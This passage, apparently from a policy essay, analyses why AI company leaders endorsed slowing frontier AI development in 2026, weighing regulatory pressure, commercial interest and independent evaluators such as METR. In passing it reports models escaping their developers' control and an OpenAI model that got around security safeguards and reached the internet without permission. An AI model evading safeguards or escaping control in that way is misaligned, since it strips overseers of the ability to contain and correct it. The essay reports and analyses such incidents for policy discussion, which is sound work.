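Job applicants may have a similar effect, if Amodei is right that rivals copy Anthropic's practices after losing recruits to it. Mowshowitz likes this mechanism, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) he worries that applicants may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

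### An angry public and the threat of a strict law

The September endorsements came less than eight weeks before the midterm elections, when politicians were threatening to intervene. In August Senator Bernie Sanders had written to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not honour their past promises to pause. By the second week of September, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

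David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". (Regulatory capture means bending the rules to suit the companies they are supposed to control.)

Four weeks after the election, Amodei asked for stricter rules and announced the delay to Anthropic's next model. This counts against Sacks's suggestion that the endorsements were a campaign stunt, since the leaders should then have lost interest once the voting was over. It doesn't rule out fear of legislation as a motive, because Democrats had won control of Congress and a strict law had become more likely. But no such law was imminent in September. President Trump could have vetoed one, and he was blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about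 AI.

Fear of a strict law also doesn't easily explain what Amodei asked for. In June, before the Hugging Face attack and Sanders's threat, he wanted the government to have the power to block releases. By November he wanted that power to also cover training and internal use. He argued that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that new regulation should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm. A company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to propose all of this, though it might still want to influence the wording.

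The explanation fits OpenAI better. The company had opposed SB 1047, and Brockman had helped launch a super PAC that supports light regulation. A few days before Amodei's September essay, while Congress was in uproar, OpenAI published a plan for mandatory national safety requirements, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). But OpenAI had also just had the most serious incident of the summer, and Altman had been discussing the need to slow down with White House officials since at least July. The timing therefore doesn't show how much the politicians influenced OpenAI and how much the attack did.

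Public hostility probably mattered mainly because it worried politicians. If it had moved the leaders directly, they would probably have responded to the most common complaints, such as those about data centres. Slower model development does little for residents who don't want a data centre nearby. Amodei addressed that complaint separately in June, when he said AI companies should cover any rise in electricity rates. His two stated reasons for a slower pace don't include public anger, though an executive would seldom admit to being swayed by it.

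### Who gains from a slower race

A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position can benefit the one that is ahead. If commercial advantage were the motive, we would expect the leading developer to have proposed the plan on terms that suited it, and the companies behind it to have objected.

Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thinks the plan does suit Anthropic. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) argues that Amodei wants the government to make rivals adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya was harsher and accused Amodei of arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Amodei did write that coordinated pacing would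 let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

The rivals' endorsements are harder to explain this way. Altman and Hassabis had little commercial reason to support a plan that would preserve Anthropic's lead. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, although the company may have had other reasons for the delay. Musk's motives are less clear, since Anthropic is a major customer for his company's data centres. He had also signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so his endorsement does little to explain what changed in 2026.

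Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman, in explaining his reasons, warned against losing control of powerful systems and against letting a few organisations concentrate the power of AI. He admitted that safety measures such as monitoring have significant costs, but said that slowing down would be well worth them.

Commercial interest explains the form of Amodei's plan better than its timing. It helps explain why he wanted a coordinated slowdown that kept the American lead, but Anthropic would have benefited from one before September too. Nolan suggests that commercial interest also limits how far companies will go. She describes Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to seem the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

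Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, thinks people can take the danger seriously without trusting the executives. In the group's *Statement* (2026), director Evan Greer urges Congress to regulate AI on the advice of independent experts and affected communities, and to avoid rules that entrench the largest companies. That advice applies whatever the leaders' motives were, but their motives matter more to advocates who are deciding which methods to use next.

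### Ideas prepared in advance

Several of the leaders' proposals resemble ideas that safety researchers had already developed, which would be expected if years of work inside and alongside the companies made a difference. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for about a year before the company offered it deeper access. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project had written about making companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. Amodei's November essay proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland doesn't claim that Amodei took the idea from the group, and Amodei could easily have thought of it independently.

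Amodei has also worked on AI risk himself since 2016, before Anthropic existed. Work inside companies can therefore explain why he had a detailed plan ready, and perhaps why he was willing to use it. But the relationships and most of the ideas predate the leaders' change of position, so something else must explain its timing.

The pressures on AI companies were evidently not enough to persuade every leader. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, even though Meta faced the same Congress and public as its rivals and its chief scientist signed the staff letter. Sanders wrote that Meta, like Anthropic, had also reported models escaping its control. Zuckerberg is more optimistic about AI than Amodei, but a company trying to catch up also has more to lose from a slowdown, so comparing the companies can't show whether his position came from belief or self-interest.

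The most likely explanation is that the models' behaviour convinced Amodei and Altman that the danger had become urgent. The staff letter then gave them a shared name for what they wanted and a sign that rivals might agree, while alarm in Congress probably made OpenAI, at least, act faster. There is no direct evidence that protests or boycotts influenced any of the leaders, though campaigners may have contributed to the alarm in Congress.

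The speed of the endorsements also fits an assurance game, in which companies will slow down once they expect others to do the same. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving had argued in the summer that the companies were not in a prisoner's dilemma. He said the danger made it irrational for any of them to continue, and that if one stopped, others could stop more easily. But an endorsement on social media is easy to make, and Hassabis and Musk did not attach a specific commitment to theirs.

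### What the companies did afterwards

Anthropic began to keep its promise about outside evaluators within five weeks. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started with a team from METR and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. By then, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has promised to admit evaluators on similar terms.

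Karpf doubts that such evaluators can restrain a company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose large fines. He expects evaluators who earn far less than the staff around them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. He instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

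METR's first results give some support to both sides. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was therefore free to disagree publicly with the company on an important point.

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that the missing evidence mattered. A law requiring evaluators, which Amodei now supports, could address part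 of Karpf's objection by preventing companies from dismissing them.

Anthropic's other main step was to delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and its protection against model theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

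The AI Futures Project has estimated how long this and related measures would delay dangerous AI. The table gives the median results of its model. Lifland describes the result for the legal waiting period as highly uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, if kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work |
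| A legal wait of 60–90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement to a model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

By this estimate, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of its length. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, so they lose much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher than the model's estimate. The group would prefer a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so it has high standards for what counts as enough.

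Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a six-week delay can use up much of one company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate doesn't measure the main benefit Anthropic hoped for, a safer and better-protected model. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of Amodei's essay, pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety work.

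OpenAI has mostly slowed down in response to specific dangers. In August it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, and later released the model. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, its proposal of 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Such limits might not restrict OpenAI much until its models came close to them.

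Anthropic delayed a model even though no incident or law forced it to, which is part of what Sacks had dared it to do. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had welcomed the summer's pauses but wanted slowdowns to be predictable, verifiable by outsiders and applied to every frontier developer. The companies have not yet agreed to anything like that.

### Records that could settle the question

The leaders' public explanations are weak evidence of their motives, because each leader was also speaking to employees, investors and legislators. Records from before the announcements would be much better evidence.

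| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Dated drafts of Amodei's September essay | Whether he had written it before Coxon resigned and Congress became alarmed |
| Messages between the four leaders before 12 September | Whether they arranged the endorsements in advance |
| Drafts of the July letter | Whether employees or executives started it, and what OpenAI changed |
| Internal orders to pause training | Whether managers cited safety failures, staff demands or politics at the time |
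| Exit interviews and notes on job offers that candidates refused | Whether the companies were losing people over safety |
| Board minutes, lobbyists' memos and bankers' advice | How much the leaders worried about new laws or the sale of shares |

Some evidence of why company leaders endorsed a slower pace may become public. The nonprofits that sued five developers in November could obtain internal documents if their case reaches discovery, and Congress could question executives under oath. Former employees could also describe what they saw, although anger at the company or shares in it may bias their accounts.

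The companies' behaviour in 2027 will provide another test. If the new Congress loses interest in AI and Anthropic still delays models it considers unsafe, fear of legislation will look like a poor explanation. If the delays stop as soon as the political threat fades, Sacks and Karpf will have a stronger case.
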